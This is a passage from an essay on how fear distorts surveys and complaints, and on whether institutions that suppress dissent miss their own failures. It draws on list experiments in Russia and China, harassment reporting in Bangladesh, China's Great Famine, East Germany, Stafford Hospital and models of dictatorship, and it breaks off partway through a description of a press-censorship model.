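*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports the results of repeating the experiment between November 2020 and June 2022. The security services had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020. Between the first survey and the last, the authorities arrested him on his return to Russia, and the army invaded Ukraine. The gap between the direct question and the list had grown to between 9 and 23 percentage points in 2020 and 2021, and was about 21 points in June 2022. On the simplest reading, perhaps a fifth of Russians were pretending to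 support the president.

The researchers had reason to doubt that reading, because people may undercount when a list gets longer, for example by answering carelessly. This would make anyone added to the list look less popular, an effect Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. To test for it, they ran the same experiment but asked about figures Russians could presumably praise or criticise without fear: Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman and former Communist presidential candidate. If nobody hides an opinion of Castro, the list and the direct question should give the same answer.

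| Whose support, and when | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
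| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

In 2021, the list reduced measured support for Castro and Brezhnev by almost as many points as for Putin. To conclude that Russians were hiding their opposition to Putin on a large scale, we would have to believe that they were also hiding a dislike of Castro, and hiding it more than in 2015. We would also have to believe that supporting Navalny just after his arrest was not sensitive, since the list and the direct question gave nearly the same figure for him. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that lists deflate everyone's support. If so, Putin would be about as popular as the polls suggested, and Navalny considerably more popular.

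Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's, as a rough correction, leaves one point of hidden opposition in March 2021 and seven in June 2022. Another version of the 2022 experiment replaced the politicians' names in the lists with statements about the respondent's own life, such as being satisfied with her income. In that version Putin's gap was 29 points and Castro's 31, so the corrected figure is minus two points. But each of the 2022 gaps has a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points, so a substantial minority may still have hidden its views.

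The correction also assumes that lists deflate support for everyone by a similar amount, which Frye and colleagues admit may be wrong. If people sometimes answer at random, for example, estimates move towards 50 per cent, making popular figures look less popular and unpopular ones look more popular. This would fit the results for Putin, Castro and Brezhnev, but Grudinin's support fell from 30 per cent to 18, when random answers would have raised it. If the size of the error varies between politicians in some unknown way, the experiments cannot establish how popular any of them is.

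People who refuse to talk to interviewers are missing from both figures. In the 2020 to 2022 surveys, 43 to 54 per cent of the people interviewers approached agreed to take part. If opponents of the government were more likely to refuse, both the direct question and the list would overstate Putin's support, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### The dispute over support for China's government

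In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. They regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the anonymity of a list. They also estimate that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

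Nicholson and Huang, in *Making the List* (2022), likewise found that people overstated their trust in the central government, but concluded that a majority did trust it. They found that people trusted the central government more than local governments, and also feared it more. People also overstated their support for ending the presidential term limit, and the study produced no evidence that a majority favoured removing it. Falsification may therefore change which side appears to have a majority on one question and only exaggerate a real majority on another.

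In *Support for government in China*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel collects the estimates and objects that list experiments introduce their own errors. The experiments he lists put support for the national government or its leaders at between 62 and 77 per cent, well below what people say when asked directly. The exception is an early study that found a difference of only four points. The experiments asked about trust, confidence or support, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

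The Russian results cast doubt on how much of the Chinese gap comes from fear. Measured support for Brezhnev, who had been dead for almost 40 years, was 22 points lower with a list than with a direct question, and a similar error would account for much of the Chinese difference between 90 per cent and 65. Carter and colleagues may still be right that lists don't reassure everybody, which would bias the estimates in the opposite direction. To learn how far the two errors offset each other, researchers need to use the same kind of list to ask Chinese respondents about topics that nobody is afraid to discuss.

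For *In Government We Trust*, Huang, Intawan and Nicholson tried to measure trust without asking for opinions, using an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or images. Their Chinese participants showed automatic trust in the government, but it was unrelated to the trust they expressed in words. Better-educated people and city dwellers showed more automatic trust but expressed less. These results give some reason to doubt that trust in China is all pretence. But automatic trust, which the researchers trace partly to early schooling, is little evidence of whether people think a particular policy is hurting them.

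Even a perfect list experiment would give a government only a percentage. It could learn that a third of the population opposes it, but not what they object to or which officials have mistreated them. To act on a failure, it needs reports about particular places and people, which are also the reports most likely to bring retaliation.

### Reports that a worker can deny

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, examines how an organization can obtain reports of misconduct. The model has a principal, such as a company's head office; an agent, such as a factory manager, who may misbehave; and a monitor, such as a worker, who sees what the agent does. The manager can threaten to punish the worker if head office steps in.

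If head office investigates only when a worker complains, the manager can tell from any investigation that she has complained. He can threaten to dismiss her if there is an investigation, and if the threat works, she keeps quiet, no investigation follows and he never has to dismiss her. If head office also investigates a fifth of the managers nobody has complained about, a manager who made the same threat would, in one case out of five, have to either dismiss a worker who had kept quiet as he wished or let people see that he does not keep his word.

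Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that workers will stop reporting to head office if it responds too closely to what they report. Head office has to make the link between reports and its actions less clear by investigating some people without cause and sometimes giving a report no visible response. Officials who want truthful reports therefore cannot act on them as precisely as they would like.

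In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea among garment workers in Bangladesh. They worked with a manufacturer that employed more than 25,000 people and whose senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. In 2021 interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to nine groups and asked the groups the questions in different ways.

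The interviewers asked workers directly in some groups and used what the researchers call hard garbling in others. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the interviewer told the worker that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". The survey always recorded a real "yes" as "yes" but changed some "no" answers to "yes". If a supervisor saw the records, a worker could therefore claim that she had answered "no" and the computer had changed it.

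The researchers can recover the true share of "yes" answers because they know that the system changes 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes". Suppose 77 of 1,000 workers say that their supervisor has sexually harassed them. The system changes about 185 of the other 923 answers, so the records contain 262 "yes" answers, or 26.2 per cent. The researchers subtract the 20 per cent that would appear if nobody had complained, then divide by the 80 per cent of "no" answers that the system leaves alone, which gives (0.262 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 7.7 per cent. If a supervisor obtained the list of workers recorded as answering "yes", only 77 of the 262 people on it, or 29 per cent, would have accused anyone.

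In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed an older method, in which the person answering does the randomising. She might roll a die in private and answer either the sensitive question or a harmless one, depending on the number. But people often ignore the die and give the safest answer. With hard garbling the computer adds the false answers, so the method does not depend on a frightened worker's willingness to say "yes" when she has nothing to report. The computer can also change a fixed number of answers instead of leaving the number to chance. This makes the estimates more precise, especially for rare events, but protects workers less well if the data leak.

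VoxDev, where the researchers published an account of their results, gives the following shares of workers who reported each kind of treatment:

| | Asked directly | With hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

If the figures with hard garbling are correct, the direct question uncovered nearly three quarters of the threats but only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment. Fear therefore distorted how common each kind of abuse seemed relative to the others, as well as the total. Senior managers who relied on direct questions would have thought threats were more than five times as common as sexual harassment, when they were less than twice as common. Deniability raised reporting by men at least as much as by women.

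The researchers tried two other ways of reassuring workers. Chatting about family and hobbies before the questions made no clear difference, and may have discouraged men, perhaps because the interviewers were women. Leaving out questions that identified the worker's supervisor and production team had little clear effect either, although Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) reported in a July 2022 draft that it raised reports of physical harassment by 279 per cent. Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) no longer found an increase in the version they presented at a conference in Sydney. The effect of hard garbling stayed large throughout.

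Nobody has an independent record of what the supervisors did, so deniability may also have encouraged some false accusations. Other evidence makes it likely that most of the additional reports were true. In an earlier survey of garment workers, conducted in their communities rather than through their employer, 20 per cent said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 per cent said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, which explains part of that difference but probably not all of it. The researchers think that even the figures with hard garbling are too low.

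From the reports, they estimate that 40 per cent of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and 72 per cent had at least one who reported threats. Among the teams with one report of sexual harassment, a second worker came forward in only 8 per cent. The company could not solve the problem by dismissing a few bad supervisors. If it had required a second worker to confirm each report before it acted, it would have missed most cases.

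Relying on several accusers can also fail for reasons other than isolation. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to judge whether a defendant has committed at least one offence. If witnesses risk retaliation and conviction brings a severe punishment, their reports can become almost completely uninformative, and offences remain frequent. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that harsher penalties can make testimony less reliable where offenders can retaliate.

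Hard garbling limits penalties because the records include innocent supervisors along with guilty ones. A company could send everyone on the list to a training course or review their conduct more closely, but it would have to investigate before dismissing anybody. A claimant wrongly refused benefits faces a similar limit. She could safely help the benefits office estimate how many mistakes it makes, but to get her own money she has to tell it which decision was wrong, and after that she cannot plausibly deny having complained.

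## Whether institutions that silence complaint miss their own failures

A claimant who fears the benefits office may keep quiet about a wrong decision. If enough people keep quiet, an institution could overlook a failure that hurts thousands or even millions of them. The argument is that suppression lowers the reporting rate, so officials know less about what is happening and correct the failure late or never.

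The argument fails if people report problems despite the danger, if officials learn of the problems in some other way, or if officials know about them and do nothing. Bad government may also cause both the silence and the failure. A ruler who cares little about his subjects is likely to harm them and to punish them for complaining, and he might go on harming them even if he knew everything. To tell whether silence itself did any damage, historians have to establish what officials knew, when they knew it, and what they did about it.

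### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The Communist Party moved almost all peasants into "people's communes", which took over their land, tools and kitchens. It also sent millions of farm workers to build dams or make steel. Harvests fell, the state went on collecting grain, and people in the countryside starved. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates ranging from 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

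*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao made the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun confess in 1958 that they had been too cautious. Some provincial leaders lost their posts for the same reason, while enthusiasts won promotion. Having seen what happened to sceptics, local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, compared with the roughly seven that farmers in China harvest now. All 22 provinces for which the paper gives figures overstated their 1958 output, from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong.

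The central government had few ways of checking. It had closed the private grain markets, so it could not detect a shortage from rising prices, and the newspapers were celebrating the records. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

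Leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating the harvest, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for false reports and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain. The sown area fell by about 10 per cent in 1959.

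That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the campaign and the false harvest figures. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting high yields as the harvest shrank. Fan and colleagues estimate how many people died by comparing each year's death rate with the average for 1955 to 1957:

| Year | Estimated excess deaths | What the central government did with grain |
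|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 4.1 million | Took more from the countryside although the harvest fell by 15%; net exports reached 4.2 million tonnes, the most in two decades |
| 1960 | 10.1 million | Took slightly less; net exports of about 2.7 million tonnes |
| 1961 | about 2 million | Took much less and imported 5.8 million tonnes |

Fan and colleagues inferred what Mao and the provincial leaders believed in 1959 from the movement of grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away or would receive. Provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages, and after 1958 they largely kept those figures to themselves. Records for 1954 to 1966 show that, by 1959 at the latest, provinces were selling back more grain where the famine was worse. Beijing's transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials apparently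 knew about the famine roughly two years before the central government acted as if it knew.

A government that knew about the famine and did not care would have moved grain in the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the Party's main supporters, that Mao lost much of his authority in 1962 because of the famine, and that he eventually reversed his policies. They also report that in late 1960 he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted what his colleagues told him.

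The historian Zhou Xun drew the opposite conclusion from Party archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016). Zhou reports that in April 1958, before the contest over harvests began, the Party's central office described food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In September officials in Yunnan documented nearly 24,000 deaths in and around Luliang county, where they had forced villagers to work on irrigation projects for more than ten hours a day with very little food. The province sent the report to Beijing. Mao called it a good report and said the province had learned its lesson. The province's Party secretary later became minister of public security.

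The same archives contain plenty of evidence of suppression. In Luliang, officials denounced the man who first reported the deaths and purged others who tried to report them. A Party secretary in Guizhou had the police confiscate about 100 letters of complaint. One of them, addressed to Mao, described mass starvation and exaggerated harvests. Its author was sent to do hard labour. Yet people kept writing. In the first half of February 1959, the Shandong provincial committee received 266 letters about food crises, some of them passed down by the Central Committee in Beijing.

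Zhou therefore shows that the leaders knew people were starving, but Fan and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the leaders knew how many or why. The false harvest figures made true reports of hunger easier to explain away, because a leader who believes in a record harvest will tend to blame hunger in one county on its officials, as Mao did in the case of Yunnan. This hardly excuses Mao, because he had punished the people most able to correct him.

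Honest reports might still have come too late to change how much grain the state collected. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they think necessary to prevent mass death. Some regions must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates were highest where farmers grew the most grain per head, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues trace it to quotas that the state set in advance based on past harvests, under which it took a larger share from productive regions.

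Suppose the state wants to leave every villager 250 kilograms of grain. It expects 400 kilograms per head in a rich region and 280 in a poor one, so it sets quotas of 150 and 30. Both harvests are then a quarter smaller than expected, at 300 and 210 kilograms, but the quotas stay the same. That leaves each villager 150 kilograms in the rich region and 180 in the poor one. Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They also cite research by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 per cent to political radicalism, because zealous provincial leaders handed over too much grain.

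Fan and colleagues object that the quotas had not always been so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million, and provinces with falling harvests went without such relief only in 1959 and 1960. They take this as a sign that Beijing did not know about the losses. Their explanation overlaps with that of Meng and colleagues, who blame the inflexibility partly on poor communication and political tension. Subtracting Meng and colleagues' percentages from 100 therefore does not give the share attributable to silence.

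On this evidence, bad policy started the famine and silence helped to prolong it. By Fan and colleagues' figures, about eight million fewer people would have died if relief had begun early enough to hold deaths in 1960 to the level of 1961. But accurate reports would have saved those lives only if Mao had acted on them, and he had shown little sign of doing so in 1958.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. He contrasted China with India, which was also poor but had no famine comparable to China's after independence. Officials learn from newspapers about hunger that their subordinates would rather hide. Voters learn about it too, and can punish a government that does nothing. Sen often cited a 1962 speech in which Mao told Party officials that without democracy, leaders do not understand what is happening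 below them.

China had neither a free press nor contested elections, so its famine can't show which would have mattered more. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess later compared Indian states and found that governments distributed more food after a bad harvest where more people read newspapers. This supports Sen but doesn't show whether the newspapers informed the governments or embarrassed them. Sen also recognised that a free press does much less about ordinary malnutrition, which is seldom news. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher normal death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had.

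### East Germany in 1989

East Germany came close to Hirschman's type of organization that allows neither exit nor voice. The government punished public criticism, and in 1961, after about 2.7 million people had left for West Germany, it built the Berlin Wall to stop further departures. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands did. Crowds in Leipzig and other cities began to demonstrate. The Wall opened on 9 November, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

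In 1970 Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, which implied that an open border would reduce protest. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he acknowledged that the two had together brought down the East German regime in 1989. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, had already pointed out that events there contradicted the earlier theory. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean either that they were staying although they did not like it, or that the government would not get rid of them.

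In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), the sociologist Steven Pfaff examined the relationship between exit and voice across the whole country, using police reports, Party and Church documents, dissidents' manifestos and a statistical comparison of counties. He argues that the mass departures gave protesters something to rally around, and that a shock from outside may be necessary to start a revolt where the state is centralised and watches everyone closely. In 2003, he and Hyojoung Kim had reported that protest in a county tended to increase with emigration up to a point and then decline. A few departures encourage the people who stay, but a large number break up groups of friends who might have marched together.

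The queues at the Hungarian border also showed East Germans who hid their discontent that they were not alone. The government needed this information less, because its security service, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time and had more than 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. The Stasi regularly compiled reports on the public mood. One from 9 September 1989 listed reasons people were leaving, including shortages of goods, poor medical care, restrictions on travel and the behaviour of bureaucrats. East Germans also sent state offices hundreds of thousands of petitions a year about housing, repairs and other everyday problems. Erich Honecker, who led the country until October 1989, later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could learn the same things from the Western media.

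For East Germany, the argument fails at its second or third step, depending on what we count as the institution. The Stasi knew a great deal about why people were unhappy, while Honecker could have known but did not want to. Suppression may also have contributed to his ignorance, because people who have seen critics punished are unlikely to press unwelcome reports on their leader, and Stasi officers tended to blame discontent on Western influence. Still, East Germany is poor evidence that a state collapses because it cannot find out what its citizens think.

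Better information might not have saved East Germany. Hirschman regarded the country's disappearance as the ultimate penalty for suppressing exit and voice for so long. Critics reply that East Germany could survive only by stopping its citizens from leaving, because they were entitled to citizenship in West Germany, which was larger, richer and freer. Poland and Hungary could hold free elections and remain countries, but a liberal East Germany had little reason to exist. If its leaders had listened carefully, they would have learned that many people wanted something the state could not give them.

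In Poland, strikes had made the depth of discontent obvious since 1980, yet the Communists still lost power in 1989, a few months before those in East Germany. The Soviet Union no longer sent troops to rescue its allies, which mattered greatly in both countries. The East German case fits Hirschman's prediction that people who have long held back will destroy an organization instead of reforming it, but it gives much less support to the claim that the leaders were surprised because nobody had told them about the discontent.

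### Stafford Hospital

Institutions in a democracy can also fail to act on complaints. Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, did not receive basic care. Relatives described patients lying in soiled sheets or unable to reach food and water. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital for the National Health Service, and reported in 2010 and 2013.

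Patients and relatives had complained throughout. Francis found that the trust's board did not listen to them enough, and that complaints reached the directors mostly as statistics, without the detail they needed to understand what was wrong.

Many staff kept quiet. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that she had reported colleagues for falsifying waiting times and that some of them had threatened her. Doctors who were worried about the hospital often did not pursue their concerns. Francis described low morale, fear and a widespread belief that speaking up would change nothing.

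The shortage of nurses resulted from cost-cutting, not silence. The trust was cutting posts while it tried to qualify as a "foundation trust", a status that gave hospitals more financial independence. Francis concluded that it had put its finances and targets ahead of its patients. Those priorities explain both the poor care and the neglect of complaints. But they do not explain why the neglect lasted so long, since national regulators and health authorities were supposed to step in when a hospital went wrong.

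The correction came from outside the trust. In 2007 published statistics showed that more patients were dying at the hospital than expected, and the trust argued that the figures reflected the way it recorded diagnoses. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died there that year, founded a campaign group and collected other families' accounts. The health service's regulator began an investigation in 2008 and published a damning report a year later. The statistics had aroused suspicion, but managers could dispute them much more easily than dozens of families' accounts of the same wards. Francis warned against using the death rates to calculate how many deaths the hospital had caused.

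We know about all three cases because they ended badly. Nobody holds an inquiry into a hospital that ignored complaints and came to no harm, and few historians look for governments that silenced their critics and corrected their mistakes anyway. If such cases are common, a list of disasters makes silencing complaint look more dangerous than it is. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who gets more voice.

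### Polluting factories in China

Since 2013 the Chinese authorities have published hourly measurements of air and water emissions from the country's largest polluters. By 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three quarters of industrial emissions. Local regulators could see every violation and often did nothing. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) found that over a third of the plants broke the limits at some point in 2019.

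The researchers randomly assigned the plants to three groups and followed them from May to December 2020. When a plant in the first group exceeded a limit, they did nothing. When a plant in the second group did, a volunteer complained privately, either to the local regulator or to the firm. When a plant in the third group did, a volunteer posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and tagged the regulator's account. Volunteers made 2,941 complaints in all.

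On an average day, about 9.4 of every 1,000 plants in the group without complaints broke a limit. Private complaints reduced this by about a quarter, to roughly 7.1, and public ones by more than 60 per cent, to roughly 3.6. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent. The effect of private complaints on emissions was too small to distinguish from chance. It made no clear difference whether the volunteer complained privately to the regulator or to the firm.

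Regulators might have moved inspectors from other plants to those that drew complaints. To check, Buntaine and colleagues covered 95 per cent of the plants in some cities and 70 per cent in others. In the cities where complaints were more common, plants that drew none did not pollute noticeably more, and sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5 per cent lower, although that estimate is imprecise.

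Regulators learned nothing new about emissions from the complaints, since volunteers took their evidence from the government's own website, so the gain must have come from some kind of pressure. Regulators had told the researchers that their main concern was to prevent unrest, and that directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs over it. The firms mostly owned the equipment they needed but switched it off to save energy, so an inspector's visit could change their behaviour quickly. In the published version of the paper, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) concluded that public complaints seemed to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

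The researchers also paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. This made regulators about 40 per cent more likely to reply and over 60 per cent more likely to provide proof of an inspection. Threatening to tell a higher level of government or a newspaper had no clear effect.

This result suggests that the regulators learned something from public complaints, or thought they did. They already knew about the failure, but they took a popular post as evidence of discontent about it. In this case the evidence was false, because the extra support came from a company's accounts. The regulators' response still helped clean the air, since the violations were real. But anyone with a small budget could direct inspectors in the same way, including a firm that wanted to make trouble for a competitor.

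### Car workers who rate their managers

In the second experiment, people reported things their employer could not easily observe. A Chinese car maker measured the quantity and quality of each production team's output, but it had no regular information on how team managers treated their workers. Cai and Wang (2020), in *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, studied 76 teams with about 1,250 workers. In half of the teams, chosen at random, workers anonymously rated their manager every month for eight months, giving marks from one to five for organization, adaptability, fairness, openness to suggestions and empathy. The manager was out of the room, and the researchers collected the forms themselves.

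For the first six months the ratings made up 20 per cent of a manager's performance score, which affected up to about 4 per cent of monthly pay and counted towards promotion. Workers who could rate their managers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to quit, a fall of more than half. Their teams' performance scores rose by 2.3 per cent. Workers who stayed did not become more productive, but their teams lost fewer experienced people and spent less time training replacements. The firm later extended the ratings to almost 20,000 workers.

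Workers in these teams reported that their managers encouraged them more and criticised them less. Managers may have behaved better because they feared a bad score or because they learned how they came across. The improvement continued in the last two months, when the ratings no longer affected managers' pay, and people hired after the experiment ended still described the managers as more encouraging. In the published version, Cai and Wang (2023) attribute the results to what managers learned.

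Pressure probably contributed too. After the firm removed the ratings from the pay formula, it kept posting them on each team's noticeboard, so managers with poor marks still had to face their colleagues. Managers may also have expected the company to bring the incentive back. But learning is more plausible here than in the pollution experiment, because the ratings contained information that nobody had collected before.

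Cai and Wang doubt that workers stayed mainly because they liked being asked. Teams did better where managers clearly remembered the ratings several months later, but it made no difference whether workers remembered what the ratings had been used for. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomly decide who would remember.

An experiment by Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues, which Cai and Wang describe, isolated the effect of asking workers for their opinions. After a disappointing pay rise, the researchers invited randomly chosen workers to take a survey and told them that the firm would not see their answers. Those workers were less likely to quit, although their managers had learned nothing from the survey and made no changes. An employer who judged the firm by its resignations would have seen an improvement even though the workers' pay was still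 disappointing.

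## How much dissent a ruler can suppress and stay informed

The Chinese government lets people complain on Weibo about a polluting factory, but its censors quickly delete calls to gather outside the gates. A ruler who can choose which complaints to allow might suppress most dissent and still hear about the failures he wants to correct. If so, silencing critics would deprive him of much less information than the example of the frightened benefits claimants suggests.

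A ruler who suppresses most complaints can still hear about failures that harm many people, but he is likely to miss those that harm only a few. If n people suffer from the same failure and each complains independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of them complains is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose fear has cut q to 1 per cent. If a new tax ruins 500 families in a district, the chance that somebody complains is still over 99 per cent. If a policeman beats ten people, it is about 10 per cent, and if a clerk loses one woman's pension file, it is 1 per cent.

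But people seldom decide independently whether to complain. Fear varies from place to place and is likely to be greatest where officials have the most to hide, as in Luliang county in 1958, where officials purged people who tried to report thousands of deaths. A district boss who can frighten one family can probably frighten all 500. A single complaint helps only if somebody with power picks it out from the unfounded ones.

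### The minimum and the ceiling

In his 1974 article, Hirschman drew on a paper by Stein Rokkan, a Norwegian political scientist who had used exit and voice to reinterpret how European states formed. Hirschman took from it the idea that every organization has a minimum and a maximum level of both exit and voice. Above the maximum, so many people leave that the organization disintegrates, or protest becomes so disruptive that the organization cannot function. Below the minimum, managers get too little feedback and performance declines. A state has to prevent its regions from seceding, though it can let individuals emigrate, so most of its feedback has to come through voice.

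Rokkan argued that rulers in the centre of Europe had to concentrate so much power to hold their territory together and control their borders that they also crushed voice. Hirschman thought this left voice far below the level that long-run stability required. States on the edge of the continent could control their borders more easily and kept a better balance. On this account, some rulers destroyed voice as a side effect of trying to stop people and provinces from leaving.

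The claim that a state needs a minimum of voice is hard to test, because Hirschman did not specify how much. We can explain any repressive state's survival or collapse afterward by saying that it had enough voice or too little. The minimum may also matter little to a ruler who fears losing power soon. Hirschman had treated lost feedback as the main drawback of suppression, but in 1974 he added that this loss is mostly long-run, while a ruler has to pay for police and prisons immediately.

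### Two out of three

Rulers who want to allow more criticism may find it hard to do so gradually. Hirschman argued that when people have long been unable to leave or speak, a government that then lets them speak but not leave may face more protest than it can tolerate. He thought nineteenth-century Europe would have been more turbulent or more repressive if millions of people had not been able to emigrate to the United States and elsewhere. He cited a study by J. S. MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that provinces with little emigration had a higher socialist vote and more militant workers than provinces with a lot of it. MacDonald traced the difference to land tenure and how farming was organized, so emigration may not have been the reason some workers were less militant.

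Hirschman then proposed what he called a theorem. A state can control only two of three things: how many people leave, how much they protest, and how much repression it uses.

| | Exit | Voice | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba under Fidel Castro | Hundreds of thousands left, including many skilled workers | Suppressed | Limited |
| The Soviet Union under Stalin | Suppressed | Suppressed | Far greater than the leaders had probably intended at first |
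| The Soviet Union after Stalin | Strictly controlled | More dissent than the authorities had planned for | Limited |

Castro wanted little dissent but, Hirschman believed, did not want an all-powerful secret police either, so he let his opponents leave the country. Stalin's successors kept the border closed but were less willing than he had been to terrorize people, so they had to put up with more criticism.

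Hirschman did not want to overstate the theorem. He took from Ronald Dore, a British sociologist who studied Japan, the point that permission to leave hardly reduces protest in a country whose people cannot imagine living elsewhere. Castro may have been lucky that so many Cubans could imagine living in Miami. East Germany later provided a different counterexample, since protest there grew after Hungary opened its border.

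The theorem is about what a state can control, but the choice also affects what its leaders know. Castro's solution removed many of the people who would have complained, much as private schools did for the head teacher who then received 75 per cent fewer complaints. Stalin's solution prevented complaints from arising. Stalin's successors received more criticism than they wanted, and could have learned from it.

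### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" that faces any ruler who relies on fear. The more the ruler threatens his opponents, the more reason everyone has to profess support, and the less he can tell who really supports him. Kuran was mainly interested in what citizens fail to learn about one another when they hide their opinions, while Wintrobe was interested in what the ruler fails to learn about them.

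Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania since 1965, seems to have suppressed so much dissent that he didn't know how unpopular he was. On 21 December 1989, after soldiers had shot protesters in the city of Timișoara, he called a mass rally in Bucharest, evidently expecting the usual applause. The crowd began to jeer while he was speaking, and a firing squad executed him four days later.

Wintrobe thought a ruler could buy loyalty by paying generals, officials and other supporters more than they could earn under anyone else. The ruler then has some reason to trust them, because they would lose a lot if he fell. But he can infer only that they want him to stay in power. A well-paid governor may be loyal and still lie about the harvest, especially if the truth would lose him his job.

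The dilemma is less severe if people know which opinions are dangerous to express. A ruler who reliably punishes calls for his removal but never punishes complaints about bus services can still learn about the buses. For this to work, he has to make the distinction clear, and his officials have to respect it even when the complaints are about their own work.

### Why a dictator might want a freer press

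Two formal models explain why some rulers allow criticism that they could suppress. In one, published in 2009 by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, a dictator decides how free to leave the media, and officials decide how hard to work. Free media help the dictator see which officials are failing, so officials have more reason to work hard. But the same news reaches citizens, who can try to overthrow him if they learn that he governs badly.

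Whether a dictator accepts the risk of a free press depends on how much he needs competent officials. Suppose he collects 40 in taxes with a censored press and 60 with a free one, because officials work harder, but a free press also gives him a 10 per cent chance of losing power and all his income. Without oil, he expects 54 with a free press and 40 with a censored one, so he allows a free press. If he also receives 300 from oil wells, whose output doesn't depend on his officials, he expects 324 with a free press and 340 with a censored one, so he censors it.

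Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested the prediction by following many countries over time, and found that media were less free where there was more oil, particularly under dictatorships. Comparing each country with itself rules out lasting differences, such as religion or colonial history, as explanations. But oil money could also increase censorship by paying for more police, so the result supports the model without establishing that dictators reason this way.

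In the other model, a ruler can choose something between a free press and a silent one. Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, a draft that he later revised for publication, set out to explain why China's Communist Party allowed investigative journalism while it was holding 29 of the 127 journalists known to be in prison worldwide. The model has a central government, many local officials and many communities. They act in this order:

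1. The government sets the officials' wage, the punishment for an official whose community appears in a bad news report, and the number of such reports it will allow.
2. Each official who has an opportunity to steal decides whether to take it.
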